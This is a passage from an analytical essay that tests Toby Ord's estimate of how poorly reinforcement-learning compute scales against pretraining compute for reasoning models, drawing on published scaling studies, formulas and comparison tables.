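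Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, whose data Ord used, had credited RL and longer reasoning about equally. They compared the base model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off, but even then the newer model wrote chains about twice as long. If scores rise 30 points with each tenfold increase in length, doubling the length adds about 9 points, more than the entire gain that Ord found at equal length on the imitation AIME. Comparing the models at the same number of tokens removes that effect.

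The choice of base model is a guess. If Anthropic started Claude 3.7 Sonnet from something better than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, RL would account for even less of the gain. The comparison also can't give an RL slope, because one model had no reasoning training and the other had an unknown amount.

Even for the same two models, the division of credit between RL and longer thinking also depends on which is added first. Ord adds RL first, at a fixed length, and then lengthens the chains. If an analyst lengthened the base model's chains first and the base model couldn't make use of them, that step would add almost nothing, and RL would get credit for nearly all 49 points on the imitation AIME.

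### Does more RL raise the ceiling?

Readers of Ord's essay objected that his slopes come from the part of the curve where more thinking still helps, so it is unsurprising that thinking longer takes less compute there than training more. Every model eventually reaches a point where extra thinking stops helping, and RL is meant to raise that ceiling. Taken literally, Ord's rule implies that a model with a ten-thousandth of the RL could catch up by thinking 100 times longer, but a model that has barely learned to reason probably can't benefit from that much thinking.

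Ord agrees that RL lets models make use of longer chains of thought, and considers this the main way it has helped. But he argues that a developer can't use RL to avoid rising inference costs, because most of the benefit comes only when somebody pays for the longer chains.

The disagreement is over whether the return to RL includes the gains from the longer thinking it allows. Suppose tenfold more RL adds 15 points at a fixed thinking time, and each tenfold increase in thinking adds 30. If the extra RL doesn't change how long the model can usefully think, it is worth 15 points. If it allows chains three times longer, the total gain is about 30 points, and if it allows chains ten times longer, 45. OpenAI describes o3 as using an extra order of magnitude of both training compute and inference-time reasoning, which resembles the last case. Ord counts only the first 15 points as the return to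 RL, since users pay for the longer thinking, but someone who wants to know the best a model can do would count all 45.

Epoch AI disputes how long the extra cost of longer thinking lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 reached it that December with about 5 million, at roughly a third of the price. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, after a year to a year and a half, ten times as much thinking would cost no more than the shorter chain did at the start. Anyone who needs the newest capability at once would still pay the higher price.

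*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial test of the ceiling objection. It reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK's AI Security Institute. On the five main benchmarks, it compares three generations each of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Each attempt could use up to 5–30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times typical limits. When the conversation grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. It could also submit answers repeatedly, with or without being told whether they were right.

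Newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets, solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens. Success on software tasks rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

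METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, explains why this matters for comparisons like Ord's. If a new model only did the same work more cheaply, its curve of score against spending would shift left by a constant factor, and one number would describe the improvement. METR sees some reason to believe that new models instead reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any level of spending. McFadyen and colleagues likewise attribute most of the gain between generations to solving more tasks more reliably, and less to using fewer tokens. Ord's threefold token saving is a leftward shift, so it describes only scores that the older model can reach.

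This supports the objection that training raises the ceiling, but it doesn't show how much of the rise comes from RL. Successive models differ in pretraining, data, training methods and RL compute, and the laboratories don't publish those differences. The tests also support Ord on cost, since the newer models showed their advantage at budgets of millions of tokens.

Longer chains can also reflect larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute because a task is larger, and would also take a person longer, from using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. The Decoder reports that agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a human expert a minute, millions on one-hour tasks and billions on one-week tasks. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies human time by 60 but tokens by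 about 1,000, so the larger task uses about 17 times as many tokens per minute of human work. Part of that increase may come from agents repeatedly processing their earlier text.

The ceiling may also depend on how long a model's rollouts were during RL. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, uses "compute extrapolation" to mean that a model keeps improving beyond the compute per task used in training. He sets the boundary at the level below which 99% of training compute falls, so that one exceptionally long task doesn't move it. A model trained on chains of up to 100,000 tokens shows no extrapolation if it does no better with a million.

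Tillman believes that o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were in that position. If the developer of such a model wants it to use chains ten times longer, the RL rollouts have to become ten times longer too, which multiplies RL compute by ten for the same number of rollouts. If Tillman is right, the right-hand o1 plot shows gains within the range of thinking lengths that RL had already covered, and gives no evidence about longer thinking.

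He thinks laboratories began to overcome this limit only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. Extrapolation is probably easier in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. Where it works, a developer can increase thinking time without a matching increase in RL compute, as Ord assumes when he uses separate slopes. The AI Security Institute's rising curves are what we would expect if the models were extrapolating, but they don't prove it, because developers don't disclose how much compute they use per task in training.

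## How does the estimate get from thinking time to pretraining compute?

Ord's two-to-one rule relates RL compute to thinking time. He also needs a conversion from thinking time to pretraining compute, which OpenAI's charts don't provide. He takes it from two older studies of how far training and inference compute can replace each other, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) and *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023, for Epoch AI). Ord reads both as equating a 100x increase in training compute with roughly a 1,000x increase in inference compute.

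The two-to-one rule then turns 1,000x more inference into 1,000,000x more RL. In general,

decades of RL = decades of pretraining × inference decades per pretraining decade × RL decades per inference decade

and Ord's values are 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. He calls the result "an educated guess". If a decade of pretraining were worth one decade of inference instead of one and a half, the answer would fall from 1,000,000x to 10,000x.

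Ord illustrates a millionfold increase with the 200,000 chips that xAI used for Grok 4. Gaining one more GPT level through RL alone would mean replacing each chip with five new data centres the size of the original, then running them on five years of the world's electricity. He also estimates that by November 2025 developers had already scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. At his exchange rate, that increase was worth about one GPT level, and gaining a second through RL alone was infeasible.

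### Search and training in the game of Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play it on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He used AlphaZero, in which a network plays against itself, searches a tree of possible moves before each turn, and learns to prefer the moves the search favoured.

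The size of the tree determines how much compute the player uses at test time. All the agents searched 64 positions per move during training. To measure the trade-off, Jones took saved copies of the 9×9 agents, let them search from 1 to 512 positions, and rated their play. He found the combinations of training and search that reached each level of strength with the least compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the tree had shrunk to a single position.

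At 15x more thinking time for each 10x of pretraining, 100x more pretraining is worth 225x more thinking time, well short of the 1,000x that Ord attributes to Jones. Squaring 225, as the two-to-one rule requires, gives about 50,000x more RL for 100x more pretraining. Using Jones's number therefore lowers Ord's estimate by a factor of 20 and the ratio of slopes from 3 to about 2.35.

AlphaZero starts from a random network and has no pretraining stage, so all the training compute in the Hex experiment is RL compute. Read literally, Jones found that 10x more RL is worth 15x more thinking, while OpenAI's charts suggest that it is worth only about 3x more. The Hex result therefore contradicts the first step of Ord's estimate, from RL to thinking time, unless Hex is a poor guide to language models, in which case it can't support the second step, from thinking time to pretraining.

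AlphaZero's training arguably resembles pretraining more than it resembles the RL that produced o1. The tree search gives the network a preferred answer at every move, much as a text gives a language model the right next token, whereas a reasoning model may get one score for a rollout of thousands of tokens. This is a reasonable defence of using Hex as a stand-in for pretraining, but nobody has tested it. Jones's experiment was also tiny, with its largest agents using about 10¹⁷ FLOP, around a hundred-millionth of the roughly 10²⁵ that Ord gives for pretraining a modern model.

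Jones was surprised that training and search substitute for each other so evenly, because he had expected search to need much less compute. His explanation is that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across every position the agent might meet. The same reasoning could apply to a language model thinking about one question, but it doesn't predict the rate at which thinking substitutes for training.

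### Repeated attempts by language models

Villalobos and Atkinson reran and extended Jones's experiment, so Ord's two sources are not independent. They fitted curves only to agents that followed one fixed rule for how network size grows with training, and found that the exchange rate between search and training depends on how good the agent already is. Weak agents needed slightly more than 1.6 decades of extra search to make up for one decade less training. For strong agents, 1.1 decades of search replaced 1.6 decades of training, or about 0.7 per decade. At perfect play, there was no trade-off. The estimates for this one board game therefore range from about 0.7 to about 1.6 decades of search per decade of training, with Jones's 1.18 in between.

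They also studied three ways of trading compute in other systems. Two of these, training a smaller model on more data and deleting unneeded parameters from a trained one, use more training compute to reduce inference compute, so we can't use them to estimate how much extra thinking would replace a larger pretraining run.

The remaining method, repeated sampling, can replace some training compute. The model answers the same question many times, and some procedure picks out the good answers. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the tradeoff from published results for AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 model for programming competitions. If a program can test every attempt, small models could use up to 100 times less training compute in exchange for 1,000 to 10,000 times more sampling. If only ten attempts can be submitted, using 10 times less training compute requires about 28 times more sampling, and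 sampling beyond that no longer helps.

The unlimited case comes closest to Ord's 1,000x for 100x, but it is based on little data. Villalobos and Atkinson warn that "we should not take this model very seriously" because they extrapolated the curve over twice the range of the data. In similar results from Minerva, a model trained for mathematics, accuracy levelled off after enough samples even when every attempt counted.

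For most language tasks, they generally expect 10 to 100 times more inference compute to replace about 10 times more training compute. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or can be split into easier parts, they expect 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute to replace about 100 times more training compute. Ord's 1,000x is the top of that range, and the bottom would give 100x.

Ord has also drawn a wider range from the same evidence. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, he wrote that an order of magnitude more inference is often worth between half an order and a full order of magnitude more pretraining. By that estimate, a GPT level is worth between 100x and 10,000x more inference. Under the two-to-one rule, this would become 10,000x to 100,000,000x more RL, with the million-fold estimate at the midpoint on a log scale.

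### Does the trade-off hold for chains of thought?

Neither source measured chains of thought. Villalobos and Atkinson list the technique but give no estimate for it because, in 2023, users could usually only turn it on or off, so there was no curve to fit. The closest data they found came from a method that searches over branching lines of reasoning, where accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of branches.

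This creates a mismatch in Ord's estimate. In OpenAI's chart, the extra inference that is worth 100 times as much RL comes from a longer chain of thought, whereas the AlphaCode figures are for more attempts of the same length. Extra attempts were worth much less in OpenAI's o1 results, where choosing among ten times as many answers was worth at best about 70% as much as using ten times as much RL.

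Using sampling in both links of the chain gives a very different result. One order of magnitude of training compute is worth 1.45 orders of magnitude of filtered sampling, and each order of magnitude of sampling is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of RL. Multiplying the two gives about one order of magnitude of RL per order of magnitude of pretraining, so on this calculation RL scales as well as pretraining. The calculation combines a 2022 coding model with a 2024 mathematics result, so it deserves no more trust than the estimate of a million, but it has the advantage of using the same kind of inference in both links.

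Later work has begun to measure reasoning models directly. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026), Ruiloba Portilla combined benchmark results and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He grouped the models by training compute and looked for the number of tokens at which the best ten in each group reached 70% on GPQA Diamond.

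Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to get there, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 decades, in line with the 2023 estimates. However, the two token counts he quotes differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 decades, which is almost exactly Jones's figure. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the gap was about one decade.

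These comparisons are between different models, in groups that each span half an order of magnitude of training compute. Models in two groups nominally one order of magnitude apart could differ by anywhere from half to one and a half orders of magnitude, which by itself allows a rate between about 0.8 and 2.3. Models with more training compute also tend to differ in other ways, including how much RL they received, and any effect of those differences is attributed to training compute.

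A larger model also uses more FLOP per token. Under the usual rule for dividing pretraining compute between model size and data, a 10x larger run produces a model with about three times as many parameters. The smaller GPQA models would then have used 14 times as many tokens as the larger ones but only about 4.5 times as many FLOP, or roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude more. The token figure is the right one for comparing RL with pretraining when both models think for the same length. A developer with a fixed inference budget would want the FLOP figure, with which the chain gives a few hundredfold more RL per GPT level.

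Ruiloba Portilla also cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on GPQA, MATH and a mock AIME as a non-reasoning model would have from ten times more training compute. In Ord's comparison of two Claude models, most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times longer. If both figures describe similar models, 30x more thinking and a little RL were worth about 10x more pretraining. That would be about 1.5 orders of magnitude of thinking per order of magnitude of pretraining, which would support Ord's choice.

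There may be no single exchange rate between thinking time and pretraining compute. OpenAI released the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one used about nine times as much training compute. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the larger model gained about five times as many points from extra thinking as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but fewer on tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents. Where the larger model gains more from thinking, the smaller one falls further behind as both think longer, and it needs more inference to catch up. He also found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period he looked at.

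A study of small models gives a mathematical form to the same limit. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted one law to 106 base models of up to 901 million parameters on eight simple tasks:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, k is the number of attempts at each question, and the other letters are constants. The loss falls as the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises. More attempts shrink only the last term, so a model with too few parameters or too little training data keeps the errors in the two middle terms. Under this law, inference can replace a modest amount of pretraining but no more, however many attempts the model makes. But the models made their attempts without chains of thought, and Roberts and colleagues checked their conclusions after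 fine-tuning on worked examples, without RL.

### How far the million moves

The table gives the increase in RL compute that matches 100x more pretraining, for different values of the two conversions. The columns cover ratios from 1.6 to 2.1 decades of RL per decade of inference, the range that small errors in reading OpenAI's charts would allow. An additional column, for a ratio of 1, shows the result if better methods had doubled the RL slope since o1, which Epoch AI considers possible.

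| Inference decades per pretraining decade | RL ratio 1 | RL ratio 1.6 | RL ratio 2 (Ord) | RL ratio 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (strong Hex agents, Villalobos and Atkinson) | 25x | 170x | 630x | 870x |
| 1 (long documents, Ruiloba Portilla) | 100x | 1,600x | 10,000x | 16,000x |
| 1.18 (Hex, Jones) | 225x | 5,800x | 50,000x | 87,000x |
| 1.4 (GPQA Diamond as stated, Ruiloba Portilla) | 630x | 30,000x | 400,000x | 760,000x |
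| 1.5 (Ord) | 1,000x | 63,000x | 1,000,000x | 2,000,000x |
| 2 (top of the range for most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson) | 10,000x | 2,500,000x | 100,000,000x | 250,000,000x |

The results run from 25x to 250,000,000x, but the outer rows are harder to defend. The strong Hex agents were close to perfect play and had little left to gain, and a rate of 2 is higher than any of the later measurements. If we drop those rows and keep Ord's ratio of 2, the range is 10,000x to 1,000,000x, with Ord's estimate at the upper end.

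Some of Ord's conclusions hold even if the required increase in RL compute is much smaller. For a developer already at Grok 4's scale, even a 10,000-fold increase would take two billion chips, so gaining a full GPT level from RL alone would remain impossible for the foreseeable future. The choice of row does matter for the next tenfold increase in RL compute, which is worth about 2.2x more pretraining at Ord's ratio of slopes, 2.7x at Jones's, and the full 10x if RL scales as well as pretraining.

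### Why low information per FLOP doesn't flatten the curve

Ord offers a theoretical reason for expecting RL to scale badly. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while a rollout that a program marks right or wrong supplies at most one bit of information, however long it is. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. In his later paper, he writes that the millionfold figure "fits with" this inefficiency.

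It doesn't follow from it, because a constant deficit only shifts the RL curve. To work out how fast the deficit would have to grow to flatten the curve, suppose a model's score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in the information it receives, and RL supplies d times less information per FLOP than pretraining does. Then the score after C FLOP of RL is

score = a + b × log₁₀(C / d) = (a − b × log₁₀ d) + b × log₁₀ C

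If b is 10 points and d is always 10,000, RL gives a score 40 points lower than pretraining would with the same compute, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds 10 points.

If the information deficit d instead grows in proportion to C raised to the power q, the slope becomes b × (1 − q). Halving the pretraining slope requires q = ½, so the deficit grows about 3.2 times with every tenfold increase in compute. Ord's slope, a third of the pretraining slope, requires q = ⅔, or growth of about 4.6 times per tenfold increase. Over the four tenfold increases on OpenAI's o3 chart, the deficit would have had to grow more than 450-fold. The essay's range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 is wide enough to contain such a change, but it doesn't show that the deficit grows with compute. Nobody outside the laboratories has measured the deficit at several scales for one model.

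Longer rollouts are the most plausible reason that the slope is shallower in compute than in training steps. If rollout length grows as the number of steps to the power k, compute grows as steps to the power k + 1, and the slope in compute is the slope in steps divided by k + 1. For DeepSeek's rollouts k was about 1, which halves the slope. For longer rollouts alone to reduce it to a third, k would have to be 2, so that ten times more steps came with rollouts 100 times longer. At the growth DeepSeek reported, a GPT level would require 10,000x more RL compute, leaving a factor of 100 in Ord's estimate unexplained.

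Rising accuracy can't explain much of Ord's slope. A right-or-wrong score carries the most information when the model succeeds half the time, and less as success becomes more predictable. If o3's success rate on its training problems had followed the AIME scores on OpenAI's chart, from 26% to 88%, the information in each score would have fallen from about 0.83 bits to 0.53. That is a factor of 1.6, but explaining the slope would take a factor of hundreds. The loss grows large only when the model gets nearly everything right, and a developer can prevent that by supplying harder problems. Pretraining also yields less new information per token as the model's predictions improve, so this effect may not count against RL at all.

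A shortage of suitable problems might matter more. If a developer multiplies RL compute by repeating the same problems more often, or by using problems unlike those on the benchmark, each new rollout improves the benchmark score less. Early reasoning models were especially prone to this, because RL compute was so cheap that using ten times as much was easier than writing ten times as many good problems. Once RL takes up a large share of the training budget, new problems become cheap relative to the compute used to train on them, so a developer has good reason to increase both together. If a shortage of problems flattened the early curves, the slope should steepen as spending on problems catches up.

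## Do open studies find better returns to reinforcement learning compute?

Ord's estimate depends on the slope of OpenAI's early RL curves, which may reflect how OpenAI trained in 2024 more than how RL behaves in general. Researchers outside OpenAI have since published RL curves with the settings, compute and scores that OpenAI left out. The best of these curves are steeper than OpenAI's in their middle sections, but they flatten after little more than a tenfold increase in compute.

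### A curve with a ceiling

The largest open study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, for which Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They describe a training run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. If B is 2, a model that has used ten times C_mid has made 99% of its total gain.

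Most of the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues first trained it to imitate worked reasoning, then applied RL using a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these and measured the average pass rate on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts per problem. They also trained Scout, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family.

| Run | Midpoint C_mid (GPU-hours) | Steepness B | Ceiling A | Compute increase from 10% to 90% of the gain |
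|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% | 10x |
| 8B model, rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% | 10x |
| 8B model, larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | 13x |
| Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% | 14x |
| 8B model trained on mathematics and code, code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 61.5% | 56x |

The last column is 81^(1/B), which follows from the formula. On mathematics, a run makes most of its gain over a little more than a tenfold increase in compute. The line through OpenAI's o3 chart rises over a 10,000-fold increase, which no single curve with B near 2 could do.

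The difference probably comes from what each group changed as compute grew. Khatri and colleagues scaled RL by training on the same problems more times, so their ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one method. OpenAI may have trained o3 with newer problems and a better method than it used for o1.

### The slope at the midpoint

To compare this curve with OpenAI's plots, we need its slope in points per decade. Let x be log₁₀(C / C_mid), the number of decades past the midpoint. The formula then becomes

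R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + e^(−B × ln 10 × x))

which is a standard logistic curve. A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope is a quarter of its rate times its height:

slope at C_mid = (ln 10 / 4) × B × (A − R₀) ≈ 0.58 × B × (A − R₀)

With the standard settings, B is 1.92, so the slope is about 1.1 times the distance from the starting score to the ceiling. The published constants don't include the starting score, so the table uses three plausible values.

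| Starting score | Gain up to the 61% ceiling | Slope at the midpoint | Average slope over a 100x range centred on the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41 points | 45 points per decade | 20 |
| 30% | 31 points | 34 | 15 |
| 40% | 21 points | 23 | 10 |

Averaged over a 100x range of compute, the open curve gains 10 to 20 points per tenfold increase, about the same as the 15.5 to 16.5 points that Ord read from OpenAI's charts. All three slopes are steeper than Ord's figures at the midpoint, but Ord's figures are averages over ranges of 100x and 10,000x.

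The exchange rate depends heavily on which of the two slopes we use. Ord's conversions imply that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds about 45 points on AIME. At the midpoint slope of 34 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, about 400x more RL matches 100x more pretraining. At the average slope of 15 points, the figure is again about 1,000,000x. Neither figure is a usable estimate because the scores come from different tests, but the gap between them comes entirely from where on one curve we measure the slope.

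### How well early training predicted the end

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, on the 8B model, and extended it to 100,000. For Scout, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Both runs followed the predictions closely. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of each other, and the researchers treat 2 points as the margin of error.

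Such predictions depend on which type of curve is fitted. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 hours predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, but only 74% when the first 5,000 hours were left out. The S-curve predicted 64.5% with or without those hours, and the model's pass rate did level off near 65%.

The test is easier than a doubling of compute suggests, though. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. If it started at 30%, the predicted rise over that doubling was less than two points. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the standard run was already approaching its midpoint. The experiment therefore supports forecasts of where a run will level off, but offers little help in forecasting a steep rise before it begins.

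Shorter runs can't show which curve is right. Shen and colleagues use a straight line because, they note, most of their runs cover only the early part, before scores level off. In a study of RL on 48,000 mathematics problems, Cheng and colleagues fitted two different laws to one model's scores on five benchmarks, and both fitted well. They also extended fits made at step 200 to step 350, which is only 1.75 times as many steps.

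### What a better training method changes

ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues settled on, combines several existing techniques. In Epoch AI's reply to Ord, it has more than twice the slope of plain GRPO, though at far less compute than o1 or o3 used.

Part of that difference comes from GRPO runs breaking down. A rollout that reaches the length limit is cut off before it produces an answer, and training typically became unstable once 10–15% of rollouts ended this way. The GRPO recipe, modelled on DeepSeek's, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. ScaleRL kept the share of cut-off rollouts below 5% for most of training by interrupting long chains of thought and telling the model to answer.

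The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that update the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to this mismatch. Using higher-precision arithmetic in the model's last layer to reduce it also raised the ceiling, from 52% to 61%. For a model that started at 30%, that increase alone would make the midpoint slope about 40% steeper.

With the full recipe in place, undoing any one change moved the ceiling by no more than the 2-point margin of error. Returning to an older loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. So the doubled slope comes from fixing several faults in a weak baseline, and a developer can fix each fault only once.

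OpenAI's first reasoning models may have had similar faults, but nobody outside the company knows which.

Some gains also depend on how compute is measured. ScaleRL updates the model while rollouts are still in progress, so chips are idle less often. This improves results per GPU-hour, but much of the improvement would disappear if we counted FLOP instead.

The hardware set-up also gives a rare check on how slowly chips generate text. In runs on 80 GPUs, 64 generated rollouts and 16 updated the model. Generation takes only 2 of the 8 FLOP per parameter that RL uses for each token, but it occupied four-fifths of the chips. If both groups were fully busy, each generating chip performed about one-twelfth as many FLOP per second as each updating chip. If updating also runs at pretraining speed, RL got about 27% as many FLOP as pretraining would from the same chip time. That is within the range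 of one-fifth to one-half estimated earlier from token prices.

Longer rollouts and larger batches make training slower at first but raise the ceiling. Each change moved the curve's midpoint to more than four times as much compute and added 3.5 points to the ceiling. A developer who keeps raising the ceiling this way gains about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, far less than in the middle of any one curve. This estimate is very rough because each ceiling has a 2-point error.

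### How much RL makes up for a smaller model

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared base models of different sizes. They applied GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and repeated each configuration three times. They measured the error rate L, the share of wrong answers on 500 held-out problems, and fitted

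log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

Here N is the number of parameters, E(N) is a constant for each size, and k(N) is the learning efficiency. Every tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the error by 10^(−k(N)). In one of the paper's fits for the base models, K_max is 0.135 and N₀ is 13.1 billion. A tenfold increase then cuts the error by about 10% for the 7B model, 20% for the 32B model and 23% for the 72B model. Under this fit, the cut would not exceed 27% for a model of any size.

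These slopes are shallower than OpenAI's. From a score of 50%, ten times more RL would add about 12 points for the 72B model and 5 for the 7B model. The reasons may include the use of plain GRPO and the limit of 4,096 tokens per rollout, which prevented long chains of thought.

Larger models usually scored higher for the same RL compute. The one exception was early in training, when the 32B model was ahead of the 72B model because it used less than half as many FLOP per token and so got more training steps. The 72B model overtook it later.

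The fit gives an estimate of how much extra RL a smaller model needs to match a larger one. After RL, the 32B base model got 46.0% of problems wrong and the 72B model 39.3%. At its learning efficiency of 0.096, the 32B model would need about 5.2 times as much RL compute as it had to match the 72B model. But if rollouts were equally long, the 72B model used about 2.25 times as many FLOP as the 32B model on the same problems. The 32B model would therefore need about 2.3 times (5.2 / 2.25) the RL compute of the 72B model.

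| Models compared | Size ratio | Scores after RL | RL compute the smaller model needs, relative to the larger | Implied ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B and 7B | 2.3 | 18% and 34% | about 1,900x | 8.9 |
| 7B and 14B | 2 | 34% and 45% | 26x | 4.7 |
| 14B and 32B | 2.3 | 45% and 54% | 5.7x | 2.1 |
| 32B and 72B | 2.25 | 54% and 61% | 2.3x | 1.0 |

The last column assumes that Alibaba pretrained every model size on the same amount of text, so that pretraining compute is proportional to size. On that assumption, RL scales much worse than pretraining for small models and about as well as pretraining for the largest pair. The result for the largest pair is much better than Ord's ratio of 3.

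The favourable result for the largest models is fragile. The two largest are less than seven points apart, and the versions that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions are less than three apart. The same calculation for those versions gives 1.0x, so the 72B model's extra size brought no advantage per FLOP of RL. For the base models, a second published fit gives similar results for the large pairs but about 5,500x for the 3B model.

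The law also has no ceiling below a perfect score, so under it a small model can eventually catch up with any larger one. Tan and colleagues give an alternative formula in an appendix, in which the minimum error depends on model size. If a larger model's error is already below a smaller model's minimum, no amount of RL will close the gap. Khatri and colleagues observed something similar when Scout overtook the 8B model with a sixth as much RL compute. Scout's fitted ceiling is 71%, against 64.5% for the best 8B runs, so under those fits the 8B model can't reach 70%. The multiples in the table are therefore best read as minimums.

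### Why model size is an imperfect stand-in

A developer can increase pretraining compute by enlarging the model, training on more text, or both. Comparisons between model sizes show only the effect of enlarging the model. Unlike training on more text, enlarging the model also increases the FLOP per token, which shrinks the 72B model's advantage at equal RL compute.

Models of similar size can differ greatly too. Tan and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama 3 models. Llama's 70B model peaked at about 50% on the held-out problems, while Qwen's 72B model reached about 59%. The formula fitted both families, but Llama's learning efficiency at that size was about a quarter lower, based on the fitted constants. A larger model isn't always better, even within one family. On the same test, the 4B version of Alibaba's newer Qwen3 scored 41.8% and the 32B version 41.2%.

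Even pretraining FLOP predict reasoning ability poorly after developers apply their own post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that reasoning scores vary substantially among models trained with similar FLOP, partly because of differences in data and post-training.

### Settings that have to grow with compute

A slope also depends on whether researchers adjust the settings at each budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to find the best way to divide a fixed number of rollouts:

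total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × training steps

Runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with many improved later but more overall. The best number of rollouts per problem therefore rose with the compute budget. It stopped rising at 512 on problems that the model initially solved 30–60% of the time, although the experiments went up to 2,048, and at a lower number on problems that the model almost never solved.

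Extending a run with 8 rollouts per problem would thus give a shallower slope than re-tuning that number at each budget. On the easier problems, changing the rollouts per problem altered the final score by about 9%, compared with about 2% for changing the number of problems per batch. Compute was counted in rollouts, and the best high-budget runs tended to produce longer answers, so the gain per tenfold increase in FLOP would be somewhat smaller than the gain per tenfold increase in rollouts.

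The supply of problems also limits how far the curve rises. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number of rollouts was 256, and 512 lowered scores because the model overfitted. Tan and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set up to 25 times did no harm when total practice stayed the same, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting. A moderate shortage of problems therefore needn't flatten an RL curve, though a severe one does.

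In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind increased model size with the compute budget and adjusted the batch size and learning rate to match. They studied game-playing agents rather than language models, using the shooting game Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. The agents started from scratch, so all of their training compute was RL compute.

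They rated agents with Elo, the chess rating system, by counting how often one agent outscored another on a fixed set of game levels. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax with each tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with ten times the compute of another would outscore it on about 80% of levels. Straight lines fitted between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP predicted the ratings at 10¹⁸ FLOP well. The agents' raw game scores extrapolated much worse.

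The lines had begun to flatten by 10¹⁹ FLOP, where both agents scored about 80 points below the prediction. Between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the configurations chosen using the scaling laws gained about 210 points in Starpilot but only about 120 in Craftax, roughly half the fitted slope.

In Craftax, a smaller model also beat a larger one over part of the range. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agent was giving up fighting enemies to find its way into a dungeon instead. Swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. They conclude that there may be no single scaling law that holds for every RL environment.

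### What a fixed base model can show

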